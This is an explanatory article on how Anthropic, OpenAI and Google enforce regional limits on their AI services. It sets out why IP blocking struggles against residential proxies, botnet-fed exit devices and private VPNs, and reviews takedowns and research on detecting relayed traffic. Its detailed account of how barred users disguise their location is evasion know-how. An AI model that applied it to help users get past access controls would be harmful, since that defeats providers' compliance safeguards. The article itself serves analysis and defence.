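# Regional limits on frontier AI services: residential proxies, state-backed users and how far IP blocking can go

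## How AI services decide which countries to serve and where a user is

Regional limits on frontier AI services are rules that bar people and organisations in certain countries, above all China, from using American companies' most capable AI models. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all have such rules. They enforce them partly by checking each request's IP address, which identifies the network connection it came from. This stops people who connect directly from a barred country, but it is much less effective against those who connect through another country, some of whom work for governments.

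Suppose a programmer in Shenzhen wants to use Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. She pays for a residential proxy, a service that sends a customer's traffic through someone else's home or mobile connection, and her request leaves through a router (the "exit device") in a family's house in Ohio. Anthropic receives the router's IP address, and a lookup correctly traces it to a broadband company in Ohio, in a supported country. The address does not show that the request started in Shenzhen.

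### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries they serve, and do not serve countries that are missing from them. OpenAI says it publishes no separate list of unsupported countries. Mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela are missing from OpenAI's list for its API (application programming interface, the channel through which a customer's own software sends requests to a model) and from the spring 2026 version of Anthropic's list, *Where can I access Claude?*. Taiwan is on both lists. Anthropic's list is shorter and omits Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Libya, Myanmar and Sudan, which OpenAI serves. Google keeps separate lists for the Gemini app and the Gemini API, and mainland China is on neither.

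American sanctions explain some of these gaps, such as Iran and North Korea. China's absence has more to do with the companies' own judgement of risk. OpenAI never listed China as a supported country for its API, but many Chinese start-ups built products on the API anyway. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers there that it would block traffic from unsupported countries from 9 July. The rule applied to where requests came from, so a Chinese company could comply by opening an office in Singapore.

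In September 2025, Anthropic barred any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic said that firms from restricted regions kept reaching its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites the *Financial Times* as naming ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms the rule could affect. OpenAI's help pages on supported countries include no such ownership test.

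The phrase "directly or indirectly" leaves unclear how to count ownership through a chain of companies. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60 percent of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Singapore business. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company 36 percent of the Singapore business, well under the threshold, but it controls the votes at both steps and so can run the whole chain. Anthropic's 2025 announcement gives no method of calculation, though its broader language about control would presumably cover this case. The revised Supported Regions Policy, which Anthropic announced on 8 October 2026 and which is in force from 12 November, is clearer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it covers entities that people or organisations in unsupported regions majority-own *or* control, as well as entities headquartered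 or incorporated there. A Singapore start-up is therefore also covered if a founder in Shenzhen personally owns most of it.

Anthropic calls the revision a clarification of existing policy. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, reports that the policy covers models sold through cloud platforms and resellers, and attributes the tightening to Anthropic's preparations for a stock-market listing. A company can restate an old rule because it will soon need a clean customer list, so both accounts can be true. OpenAI is also acting on resale, and EconoTimes reports that from 20 November the company will review outside platforms that connect users directly to its models.

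These regional limits are contractual. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers and their users to comply with the Supported Regions Policy, and its consumer terms have an equivalent clause. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, "accessing or offering access" from an unsupported country can lead to a block or suspension, so the rule covers resellers as well as users.

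None of the rules depends on whether a customer uses a VPN (virtual private network), which replaces the user's own address with that of a relay. OpenAI's page on unsupported countries does not mention VPNs. Anthropic's rules do not mention them either, as Nikolic (2026) points out in *Best VPN for Claude in 2026*, because eligibility depends on physical location. An American may use Claude through a VPN from a hotel in Denver, but may not use it on holiday in Shanghai, with or without a VPN. Nikolic's article is a buying guide, so he has an interest in VPNs being usable, but his small test is informative. He tried five commercial VPNs, which send many customers' traffic through shared data-centre addresses that are largely identifiable. Claude worked through all five, first on servers in his own country and then on German ones, where two of the five drew a one-click check. Anthropic evidently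 does not routinely block commercial VPN traffic.

### How a service estimates location

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes its location checks in detail. The ordinary method across the internet runs roughly as follows.

Services start with a user's IP address, which is harder to fake than people tend to assume. A sender could put a false return address on a packet of data, but the reply would go to that address, so the user would never receive the chatbot's answers. Anyone who wants to appear to be in Ohio therefore needs a working connection in Ohio, or at least one that the records place there.

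The service next looks up the network operator. Five regional registries hand out ranges of IP addresses to operators and keep public records of who holds each range. The service uses these records to learn whether an address belongs to a home broadband provider, a mobile carrier, a university or a data centre. The records also list a country, though this may only be where the operator filed its paperwork.

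Services buy a geolocation database, a commercial table that gives a best guess at the country of each address range. Vendors build these tables from registry records, location files that operators publish, and measurements of network delay. Delay limits how far away a device can be, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the device is at most 1,000 kilometres from the measuring point (5 milliseconds each way). Country-level guesses are mostly right, but city-level guesses are much less reliable. Errors arise when operators sell ranges or move them between countries and vendors don't update the tables promptly.

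Those errors sometimes block permitted users, a mistake usually called a false positive. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled *OpenAI's services are not available in your country. (error=unsupported_country)*, a user in Kazakhstan, which is on OpenAI's list of supported countries, complained of the error after a month or two of normal use. This is an anecdote, and the user may have left out details about their connection. But OpenAI acknowledges that someone who connects from an unsupported region may still be refused on the same device after returning home, which suggests that the decision depends on more than the current address.

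The remaining evidence of a user's location comes from the account. OpenAI checks the country both at sign-up and when a customer creates an API key, the credential that software uses to identify itself, according to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* Anthropic requires users to be physically in a supported location and to have a phone number from one, according to its *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. Nikolic adds that Anthropic refuses internet-telephony numbers, which anyone can rent from abroad. Payment cards also provide evidence, since their leading digits identify the issuing bank. Anthropic's support pages say the billing address must match the card's country of origin, and OpenAI blocks users whose payment method comes from outside its list of supported countries.

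A phone number shows which country's operator issued it, and a card shows where its holder banks. Neither shows where the user is, and people in barred places obtain foreign ones. The Russian technology outlet CNews, relaying the *South China Morning Post* in *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), describes Hong Kong residents who mostly register through Singaporean addresses and pay with foreign payment details, which look fine when each is checked separately.

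An account's login history can reveal a disguised location that a single login would not. Roman Dushkin, a Russian AI entrepreneur whom Kommersant interviewed for *Claude выпутывается из VPN*, gives the example of an account that appears in Europe, an hour later in South-East Asia, and an hour after that in Latin America. No passenger could make that trip, since Frankfurt to Singapore is a little over 10,000 kilometres and an airliner covers about 900 in an hour. Dushkin is an outside observer with no special knowledge of Anthropic's systems, though security teams in banking and email have long run the same test. A failed test shows only that the account used a relay or that two people shared it. The test will flag a Londoner who switches between VPN servers to watch television, and it will miss a barred user who always connects through the same house in Ohio.

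### Why a data-centre range is cheap to block and a home is not

Most of the difference depends on how many barred users a company stops, and how many permitted ones it loses, for each address it blocks. In an invented but reasonable example, a commercial VPN has 100,000 customers behind 2,000 addresses, all in data centres. Those addresses fit into eight blocks of 256, so a service can block the VPN by adding eight lines to a list. No home connections are blocked, because the addresses all belong to data centres. Investigators can easily find the addresses by subscribing to the VPN and recording the ones it assigns, and vendors sell the results.

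Blocking that VPN also blocks its permitted customers, including people who follow ordinary security advice by using it on airport Wi-Fi. That is probably why Anthropic let Nikolic's connections through. A service also can't refuse all data-centre traffic, because business software that calls a model through the API usually runs in a data centre, and refusing it would cut off many of the best-paying customers. This leaves some room for private VPNs, which serve a single user or group from an address nobody else uses. A private VPN may run in a data centre like any other server, but it doesn't have the many customers that would reveal it as a VPN.

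Suppose that 20 homes in a broadband provider's range of 65,536 addresses are relaying proxy traffic. Blocking the whole range stops the 20 relays but also blocks more than 3,000 other addresses for each relay. Blocking only the 20 requires finding them first. Many providers also change their customers' addresses from time to time, so the relays have to be found again and the old block falls on another customer. Even a correctly placed block may cut off a family that pays for Claude and whose router is carrying the traffic. Proxy sellers also have a great many homes to draw on, so a proxy user blocked at one address can move to another.

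Carrier-grade NAT (network address translation) makes this worse. The older and still very common form of IP address allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for every phone and home router to have its own. Many operators, especially mobile carriers, therefore put many subscribers behind one public address. The operator's equipment gives each outgoing connection a port number, like an extension on a shared switchboard, and records which subscriber has which ports so that replies reach the right phone. An address has 65,536 ports. If the operator sets aside the first 1,024 and allots 1,000 to each subscriber, one public address serves 64 of them. Operators that allot fewer ports serve more.

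To the AI service, those 64 subscribers look like a single very busy user, or perhaps a relay, because questions arriving at all hours from one address are close to the pattern expected from an account reseller. If the service blocks the address because of one subscriber, it also blocks the other 63. Only the operator's logs, matched to the exact time and port, would show which subscriber was responsible, and operators do not give those to foreign websites on request. The newer IPv6 addresses are plentiful enough for each household to have its own range, which removes the need to share wherever both the subscriber and the service use IPv6, but does nothing about a relay inside the household.

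### Who is behind the address

Barred users vary in their ties to governments. Some work for a state agency or its contractors and may want help with hacking or surveillance. Others may work for companies that are not acting on state orders, such as a private AI laboratory that trains its own model on Claude's answers (distillation) while officials know and do not object. Others are ordinary developers, like the programmer in Shenzhen or many of the Hong Kong subscribers, who want help with their code and have no connection to any government.

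All of them can rent the same proxy, and on a busy exit device they could share an IP address within the same hour. The address identifies the connection but doesn't show the user's employer or motive. Better geolocation would not help here, because even a system that located every user to the metre could not distinguish an intelligence officer from a student in the same Shanghai apartment block.

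Anthropic's answer is that, for companies, the distinction matters less than it appears. In its 2025 statement, it argued that firms under authoritarian jurisdictions can be legally compelled to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the people at those firms would prefer. Outsiders will seldom learn of a secret demand, so jurisdiction may be the best available indicator of exposure to one. But a government's power to compel firms is no evidence that it has used that power, so the rule also excludes firms that have never handed over anything. How much that should count depends on how bad the worst case is. Readers who worry mainly about military use of frontier models will accept wrongly excluding many companies, while those who think most Chinese customers are writing accounting software will not. Neither argument does much to justify excluding individual hobbyists,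 who are shut out on the basis of the country list alone.

A few cases under Anthropic's policy show that a country rule and an ownership rule also need different evidence. The first case is based on Nikolic's account of the rules, and the second on The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026), which reports that Russian citizenship alone does not bar anyone.

| Person | What the address shows | Under Anthropic's rules |
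|---|---|---|
| American tourist in Shanghai, on hotel Wi-Fi | China | Barred while there |
| Russian citizen in Berlin, employed by an independent German firm | Germany | Allowed |
| Engineer in Singapore, using Claude for a firm that a Beijing company majority-owns | Singapore | Barred by ownership |
| Programmer in Shenzhen, behind a router in Ohio | United States | Barred by location |

Address checks can't catch the Singapore engineer's employer, because her address, phone number and company card are all genuinely Singaporean and she correctly passes every location check. To catch the employer, Anthropic needs shareholder registers, which vary in quality between countries, or truthful answers from the customer. Contracts can help it get those answers. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, oblige the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. Shareholder registers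 don't help with the programmer in Shenzhen, because Anthropic needs proof of where she is. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), the identity checks that Anthropic began to introduce in April 2026 can involve a government ID and a selfie. A passport establishes a person's identity and citizenship, but neither the location rule nor the ownership rule depends on citizenship.

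## Rented home connections and private VPNs

The family in Ohio whose router carries the Shenzhen programmer's requests probably does not know about it. Residential proxy companies rent out millions of such connections, usually charging by the gigabyte. They usually get access through app makers, hardware factories and hackers rather than from the owners, which keeps the supply large and makes it hard for outsiders to identify the addresses.

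### How a home becomes an exit

Many exit devices join through a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that an app maker builds into its product. The app then relays strangers' traffic in the background. The proxy company pays the app maker, typically for each download, according to CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. One proxy company valued each monthly active user at 4 to 6 US cents on its website in 2022, according to *A Closer Exploration of Residential Proxies and CAPTCHA-Breaking Services*, a study by Yarochkin, Lin and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro. At that rate, an app with a million users earns its maker $40,000 to $60,000. Some people repackage someone else's free program with the kit inside and collect the money themselves.

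*How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) lists browser extensions, smart TV apps and pirated video games among the software that relays other people's traffic through home connections. Some of these programs mention the relaying in a licence agreement, which few users read. Other people knowingly install an app that pays them for "unused bandwidth". According to the American network operator Lumen, they are still often breaking their broadband provider's terms, and a phone with such an app relays traffic through a coffee shop's Wi-Fi without the shop's agreement.

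Some devices relay traffic from the day their owners plug them in. In July 2025, Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) described more than 10 million Android devices, many of them cheap TV boxes, on which criminals had pre-installed malware. Those devices lacked Google's security protections, but certified devices can carry malware too. In November 2026, Google cut ties with a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, over malware on more than 1.3 million TV boxes. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), Videostrong got past Google's checks by loading the malware just after the owner first switched the box on.

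The Aisuru botnet is a network of at least 700,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices, according to Krebs on Security (2025), the news site of the reporter Brian Krebs. Its operators first used it to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The floods reached nearly 30 terabits per second, disrupted American broadband providers and attracted the attention of federal authorities. The operators then updated their malware so that they could rent the devices to proxy companies, which is quieter and pays more steadily. They can also earn a commission each time they force an infected device to install a proxy company's software kit, and a consent box in the kit offers little protection because the hacker can tick it.

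Google can remove apps that contain known kits if it can recognise them. Clark, Guan and Liao (2026), in *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels*, tested how well software can do this from an app's code alone. They collected 3,781 Android apps containing kits from eight proxy companies, turned each app's code into graphs showing which pieces lead to which others, and trained a classifier to name the company. They scored it by macro F1. For each company, this measure combines the share of the classifier's attributions that are right with the share of that company's apps that it finds. The results are then averaged across companies, and a perfect score is 1.

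The classifier scored 0.950 when the researchers kept apps with identical code files together in either the training or the test set. The score fell to 0.722 when they also kept different versions of the same app together. Much of the higher score had evidently come from recognising the app that contained the kit.

Finding unknown proxy apps in a large store is harder still. Clark and colleagues ran the classifier on 4,887 other apps from Google Play, at a setting that caught 95 percent of known proxy apps, and it assigned 5.2 percent of them to a proxy company. Suppose a store has a million apps and 1,000 of them contain a proxy kit. The classifier would find 950 of those but also flag about 52,000 apps without one, so fewer than two flags in a hundred would be right. The researchers therefore recommend using it to decide which apps to inspect first. Of the 1,508 app titles in their collection,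 80 percent were no longer listed on the download site they checked, but delisting an app does not remove it from phones that already have it.

### From the customer to the destination

The programmer's software first connects to a gateway, a server that the proxy company runs, and asks for an address in a particular country. The gateway picks an exit device there. Home routers ordinarily block connections that weren't started from inside the home network, so the relay software on the device contacts the proxy company's servers in advance and keeps that connection open. The request travels over it to the exit device, which makes its own connection to Anthropic and passes the data along. The answer comes back the same way.

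Anthropic sees the Ohio router's address and never the gateway's, so it would gain nothing by blocking gateways. Lumen found more than 1,000 servers behind one large network, including about 400 gateways, but none of them connects directly to the websites that users visit. Traffic is encrypted between the programmer's software and Anthropic, so the router's owner could not read it even if she noticed it. The detour adds delay, which researchers have tried to use to detect these connections.

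Yarochkin and colleagues measured how often such networks reuse addresses. Between January and September 2022, they bought access to three services, sent requests through them and recorded each request's exit address. For a reseller that bought all its exits from other companies, they recorded 117,551 distinct addresses over 140,889 requests, a ratio of 83.43 percent. For a company that also ran a paid-sharing app, they recorded 19,196 over 28,381, or 67.64 percent. For a service with its own software kit, the ratio was about 85 percent on a smaller sample.

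A website that had blocked each of the reseller's addresses after one request would therefore have stopped only the 23,338 repeat requests, about one in six of the total.

The percentages understate how much the networks differed, because repeats become more common as a sample grows. If a gateway picks at random from N addresses, n requests should return about N(1 − e^(−n/N)) distinct ones. Solving for N gives roughly 377,000 addresses for the reseller and 34,000 for the company with the paid-sharing app. These estimates are low because real gateways don't pick evenly; in the smaller network, one device in Indonesia carried 9.5% of requests. Even so, 377,000 is far below the more than 40 million addresses the reseller claimed.

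Limiting the choice to one country shrinks the pool further. When the researchers asked the company with the paid-sharing app for exits in Japan, only 22.3 percent of the addresses were distinct, and they concluded that the company probably had only hundreds of devices there. A barred user can still choose among dozens of supported countries. Price is not much of an obstacle either. The cheapest service cost $4 per gigabyte, and a thousand words of English take up about 6 kilobytes, so even with generous overhead a gigabyte carries many thousands of exchanges with a chatbot.

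### Disputed sizes

Spur, which tracks proxy networks, told Krebs on Security in October 2025 that it had seen 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* and Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* give much smaller counts, and Lumen's daily figure is smaller still.

| Counted by | Scope | Period | Addresses |
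|---|---|---|---|
| Spur | All residential proxies it tracks | 90 days | 250 million |
| IPinfo | Six providers | 90 days | Nearly 79 million |
| Bitsight | Exit addresses it observed | 55 days | 53 million |
| Lumen | More than 30 malware-backed networks | 1 day | Nearly 20 million |

These counts can all be right. A router that receives a new address every day adds 90 addresses to a 90-day count and one to a daily count. Address counts can also understate the number of infected devices, since several devices in one home share an address. Chris Formosa of Lumen made that point to CyberScoop in July 2026. He put the total at close to 60 million victim addresses, about a quarter of them in the United States, and said the number of infected devices was much higher. None of these figures shows how many homes a customer could connect through at a given moment, which matters most to an AI company.

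Some companies also dispute estimates of their address totals. Spur's list for Krebs on Security ranked Bright Data first, with 11.9 million addresses, and the Lithuanian company Oxylabs fourth, with 6.8 million. Bright Data called Spur's estimates dramatically overstated. It said it had seen no tenfold or hundredfold growth and suspected that someone was presenting other addresses as its own. Oxylabs said its pool had grown, but much more slowly than Spur claimed.

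Krebs corrected the article on 1 November 2025 because an earlier version had used Spur figures that mixed real home connections with blocks of addresses at the broadband provider AT&T that behave more like data-centre proxies. The companies may therefore have been denying figures that the article no longer includes. The correction supports them on the general point that outside counts can be badly wrong. The size of both networks remains uncertain, because Spur sees addresses only from outside and the companies have a commercial interest in how their networks look.

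Resale makes ownership even harder to determine. IPinfo found that 74 to 88 percent of addresses overlapped between providers. Lumen describes operators who control 500,000 devices but sell access to five million, renting the rest from competitors. The label an investigator gives an address may therefore depend on which seller they used.

### What happened after the takedowns

American prosecutors acted against 911 S5, one of the earliest large networks, in May 2024 with the arrest of YunHe Wang, a Chinese national. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, Wang and others infected millions of Windows computers from 2014 to 2022, mostly by hiding malware in free VPN programs and pirated software. The computers had more than 19 million IP addresses, of which only 613,841 were American. Prosecutors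 allege that Wang earned about $99 million.

The service had already closed in July 2022, after someone hacked its servers. Much of what the 2024 operation stopped was an attempt to rebuild it, and the department seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers used by the old service and its successor. Other companies had almost two years before the operation to take over 911 S5's customers.

Google's action against IPIDEA, a China-based network, is a better test because IPIDEA was in full operation. It advertised more than 6.1 million addresses, refreshed daily, with 69,000 new ones each day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that more than 550 threat groups used the network in one week of January 2026, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. On 28 January, Google said it had taken legal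 action to seize the domains that controlled the devices and was using Android's built-in protection against the apps, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026).

Lumen saw 8.5 million devices a day connect to IPIDEA's servers before the action and about 5 million afterwards, a first estimate of a 40 percent cut. It later found that IPIDEA was operating again within hours, that its traffic had fallen by about a third, and that the loss of devices settled at 25 percent for some months. The operators moved their devices to new servers by mid-May, and in early July IPIDEA passed its old size, at close to 10 million addresses a day.

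IPIDEA's existing connections to at least four other large services probably helped it refill its stock while it rebuilt. Within about a month of the action, another network moved most of its control servers from the United States to Chinese address space, beyond the reach of an American seizure order.

IPIDEA's competitors gained customers. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the tracking company Synthient, told Krebs on Security (*FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, 2026) that NetNut, run by the publicly traded Israeli company Alarum Technologies, had become much more popular after January. The FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains on 2 July. Alarum had earlier disputed that its network was a botnet. In *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group estimated that the network had at least 2 million devices and acknowledged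 that operators who lose devices start buying capacity from their rivals.

Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* tested whether NetNut's home connections left the proxy market after the service went dark on 4 July. The company, which monitors proxy networks, had seen 33 million addresses on NetNut in the previous 30 days, and found 51 percent of them on other networks in the next 14 days. Home addresses drop out of proxy networks all the time, so Layer3 repeated the exercise with a cut-off of 4 June, when NetNut was running normally. Among addresses seen within two days of the cut-off, 86.29 percent reappeared on other networks in June and 78.81 percent in July. Applying the June rates to the July addresses, Layer3 estimated that the takedown had removed about 1.06 million addresses beyond normal turnover, or some 3 percent of the 33 million.

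A single June comparison is a weak baseline, and addresses correspond only roughly to devices, but the result agrees with what Lumen saw at IPIDEA. Shutting down a proxy seller leaves most of the televisions and routers running relay software, often from several companies at once, so their connections remain for sale. Taking down the source of the malware targets the supply more directly, so the November action against Videostrong's network may have a longer-lasting effect. For barred Claude users, the takedowns of early 2026 probably meant the inconvenience of finding a new seller.

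### The companies' defence

Proxy companies say they serve lawful businesses. A retailer may want to see the prices a competitor shows shoppers in another city, and an advertiser may want to check that its adverts appear abroad. Some customers want privacy, including people with reason to hide their communications from an authoritarian government. Bright Data says every household in its network has actively opted in and that it reviews all its partners. Spur, which disagrees with Bright Data about network size, agrees that Bright Data and Oxylabs are unusual in this trade because they hold video calls with customers and forbid resale.

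Their customers' scraping is more controversial. Reddit sued Oxylabs and others in October 2025 over mass copying of its users' posts. Oxylabs replied that no company should claim ownership of public data that does not belong to it.

Synthient's *Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?* (2026) examines where the traffic goes. The company collected outbound traffic from several proxy kits, chiefly the one behind NetNut's botnet, and counted about 9.2 million targeted domains and subdomains in May. Most received very little traffic, and activity was concentrated on well-known companies such as Ticketmaster, Google and Walmart. Streaming and media sites made up 41 percent of the domains targeted through the NetNut botnet. Synthient concludes that most of the traffic is abusive and that providers "wash" their image by advertising data collection for AI as a main use.

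A list of destinations does not fully support that conclusion, since a price-comparison firm and a ticket tout both visit Ticketmaster. Synthient has only moderate confidence in its reading of the streaming traffic, and it has a commercial interest because it sells proxy detection. The mix of traffic also varies between networks. In February, advertising fraud and password attacks dominated on an IPIDEA kit, and Synthient attributed the difference to the influence of single large clients. By contrast, Spur's co-founder Riley Kilmer told Krebs on Security that AI scraping had become a major source of demand. Both could be right, since Synthient accepts that AI brings the industry significant revenue.

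Providers also have trouble ensuring consent once a kit is in circulation. Google found that boxes in the Videostrong network routinely downloaded kits from several proxy providers, including one that Oxylabs developed, though this does not show that Oxylabs knew. Layer3 found that 28 percent of NetNut's last-month addresses were reachable through Bright Data after the seizure. Its argument that Bright Data cannot have consent for them goes too far, because two televisions in one house, or one television with two kits, would put the same address in both networks, and the owner might have agreed to one of them.

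Residential proxies would still be a problem for Anthropic and OpenAI even if every household agreed to share its connection. The family in Ohio could sign up willingly and receive a fair share of the fee, and the programmer in Shenzhen would still appear to be in Ohio. She is breaking Anthropic's terms, but a proxy company that checks for fraud has no particular reason to refuse her. Lumen often sees high volumes of activity from Chinese addresses among the customers of malware-backed networks. About half of those networks are Chinese-operated, and most of the Chinese-run services refuse to offer exits inside mainland China. The traffic mostly flows out of China, which suits someone there trying to reach an American service.

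### Why a list of bad addresses ages

A company that wants to block these networks can buy a list of addresses seen in them, but such lists go out of date quickly. IPinfo's *Inside Japan's Residential Proxy Networks and the Challenges of Detecting Abuse* reports 438,847 home and mobile addresses in Japan on proxy networks in the 30 days to 8 November 2026. When the data-centre addresses that proxy services sell are included, 41.3 percent of the Japanese addresses appeared on only one day, and 55.6 percent on two days or fewer. A list that reaches customers the next morning would arrive too late to block the addresses seen on only one day.

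That somewhat overstates the failure, because addresses that stay in the pool for weeks account for more days of use than those that appear once. A list therefore catches a larger share of the traffic than of the addresses. IPinfo may also have missed days on which an address was active, and it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells fresher data than a static list. Layer3's June figures nevertheless also suggest that older address data is less reliable. Of the addresses last seen on NetNut one or two days before the cut-off, 86 percent appeared on another proxy network in the fortnight after it, compared with 37 percent of those last seen 14 to 30 days before.

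Addresses leave the pool for several reasons. Proxy companies rotate customers among devices, sometimes on every request. Owners switch the television off or delete the app. Broadband providers also move addresses between customers, so an address listed correctly on Monday may belong to a different household by Friday.

A fresh and accurate blocklist entry also blocks innocent people, because the household keeps using its connection while the relay runs. Google warns device owners that their own traffic may be flagged or blocked. After taking down a service with 178,000 infected devices, Dutch police also warned that investigators could wrongly suspect the owner of a hijacked connection of someone else's crime, according to Cybernews' *Dutch police take down malicious proxy network exploiting 178,000 devices*.

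An address on such a list is therefore better treated as a reason to look closer. Layer3 reports that Google's search engine now does something similar, showing a puzzle to visitors from known proxy addresses when their browsers have no cookies or history. The Ohio family, with months of ordinary browsing behind them, would rarely see it. Layer3 inferred this from outside and Google has not announced it, but the approach fits the problem. An AI company using it would also need evidence about the account as well as the address.

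Older public lists are less reliable. Mehanna, Rudametkin and colleagues (2024), in *Free Proxies Unmasked*, collected 640,693 free proxies from 11 websites over 30 months and tested them daily. Only 34.5 percent ever worked. Free proxies are open to anyone and differ from rented home connections, but a service that blocked every entry on those lists would mostly have been blocking proxies that never worked.

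### Private VPNs

A private VPN is a relay that one person or company sets up for its own use. Trackers cannot subscribe to it as they can to a commercial VPN, and it may never send enough traffic to stand out.

If the relay runs in a data centre, an AI service can tell that the address doesn't belong to a household. That means little for API customers, who often connect from such addresses. It is somewhat stronger evidence that a chat user is evading the regional limits, though an American who runs her own VPN for privacy would connect from the same kind of address.

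Even this clue is missing when the relay is in a home. Many ordinary routers can act as VPN servers, which lets their owners reach their files while travelling. In Japan, IPinfo found 20,909 addresses that were in both its residential proxy data and its VPN data. It had identified about three-quarters of them by scanning and had not linked them to a commercial VPN brand. IPinfo thinks always-on home equipment may explain part of the overlap. An American on holiday in Shanghai who connects through his own router in Denver appears to be in Denver, with the same address and operator as the week before, so Anthropic cannot tell from the connection that he is now barred.

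The drawback of a private VPN for the user is that its address does not change. Suppose Anthropic bans an account for its payment details, and that account always connected from one server. If a new account appears from the same server the next day, the shared address is strong evidence that the two are linked, and Anthropic can block it without affecting any innocent household. On a busy residential exit, a shared address would be very weak evidence. A fixed address also exposes groups. If a firm in Shenzhen sends forty engineers through one private relay, Anthropic sees forty accounts with the same address.

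Even here Anthropic has to be careful, because an ordinary company in Singapore may route all its staff's traffic through one office gateway, which would produce the same pattern. Hosting companies also reuse addresses, so when a customer gives up a server, the next tenant inherits its address and any block on it. This usually takes longer than a day or two, which is how long many Japanese home addresses stay on a proxy network.

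## Experiments in detecting relayed traffic

Lists of home IP addresses become outdated within days, so several research groups have tried to recognise relayed traffic by other features, such as the timing and size of its packets or the software that sends it. Some of their tests catch more than 99 percent of relayed connections, but an AI company could not run the most accurate ones because they rely on network data that it cannot see.

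The programmer's traffic goes from Shenzhen through a gateway to the router in Ohio, and her network operator sees only her connection to the gateway. The Ohio family's broadband company sees the tunnel between the gateway and the router, as well as the router's connection to Anthropic. Anthropic sees only the connection from the router.

Only the proxy company can see the whole route. The Ohio broadband company may be able to tell that the router is relaying traffic for someone, but it can't tell which country the customer is in, because the tunnel ends at a gateway. Neither company can read the request, which is encrypted. Anthropic sees little of the route, but it knows the most about the customer because it can read the prompts and knows which account sent them and how that account has behaved before.

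### Tests on the exit device's network

Relayed traffic enters the house and leaves it again, so when the router receives 40 kilobytes from Anthropic for the programmer, it sends roughly 40 kilobytes up the tunnel a moment later. Most households download far more than they upload, so a connection that uploads heavily for minutes is unusual. A close match between the data arriving on one connection and the data leaving on another is even more unusual.

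For *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024), Huang, Zhao and colleagues ran exit devices in the United States and China for three companies that pay people to share their internet connections. Between June and December 2022, they recorded more than 3 terabytes of proxy traffic in 116 million connections. They then trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to pick out the tunnels and the relayed connections to websites.

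The most conservative classifier caught 88.8 percent of relayed connections and wrongly flagged 1.91 percent of other traffic. Another needed only the first five packets of a connection, which would let an operator act while the connection was still open. It caught 93.0 percent and wrongly flagged 3.96 percent. Tunnels were about as easy to detect, with 91.4 percent caught and 2.23 percent of other traffic wrongly flagged.

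These scores come from a labelled set of 17,000 connections, not from 116 million. The set contained 6,000 relayed connections, 6,000 tunnels and 5,000 ordinary connections from two public collections, and the researchers kept back a fifth of it for testing. Other people had recorded the public collections on other networks for other purposes, and a classifier can score well on such data by learning which recording a connection came from. When Huang and colleagues left the public collections out of both training and testing, the false positive rate for relayed connections rose from 1.91 to 6.07 percent. They concluded that the extra data had improved the classifier, but the ordinary connections may also have been easy to tell apart, which would have inflated the score.

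Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Beyond RTT* by recording ordinary and relayed traffic on the same device. They installed Bright Data's paid-sharing app on an emulated Android phone, used a script to browse popular websites on it, and made 696 two-hour recordings between April 2024 and July 2025. The recordings total about 900 gigabytes and contain more than 110,000 relayed connections and about 6 million ordinary ones.

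Their first classifier caught 98.08 percent of tunnels and wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of other connections. Tunnels stood out mainly because they upload so much and last so long. The researchers then tried to identify which of the phone's other connections were relayed. For each tenth of a second, they compared the data moving through each connection with the data moving through the tunnel. Combined with ordinary timing and size measurements, this caught 95.85 percent of relayed connections, with 0.03 percent wrongly flagged. A neural network that compared the first 50 packets on each side did better, catching 99.62 percent with 0.01 percent wrongly flagged.

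Ali and colleagues tested what would happen if a proxy company disguised its traffic. The neural network's detection rate fell to 85.57 percent against one countermeasure and to 62.98 percent against a combination of two. The researchers knew of no proxy company using such sophisticated disguises, and suspect this is because broadband companies have not yet tried hard to detect proxy traffic. The 99 percent figure may therefore come from a period before proxy companies had any reason to disguise their traffic.

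Even so, an American broadband company could probably find many of the relays among its own customers. It would have some reason to look, since floods of traffic from hijacked devices have disrupted such companies, and apps that pay people to share their connections often break the companies' terms of service. A warning would help the family in Ohio, but the company's findings would help Anthropic much less. Anthropic would need a live feed of relaying household connections from broadband companies in every country it serves, and it would still have to find out where the proxy customer was.

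### Timing tests

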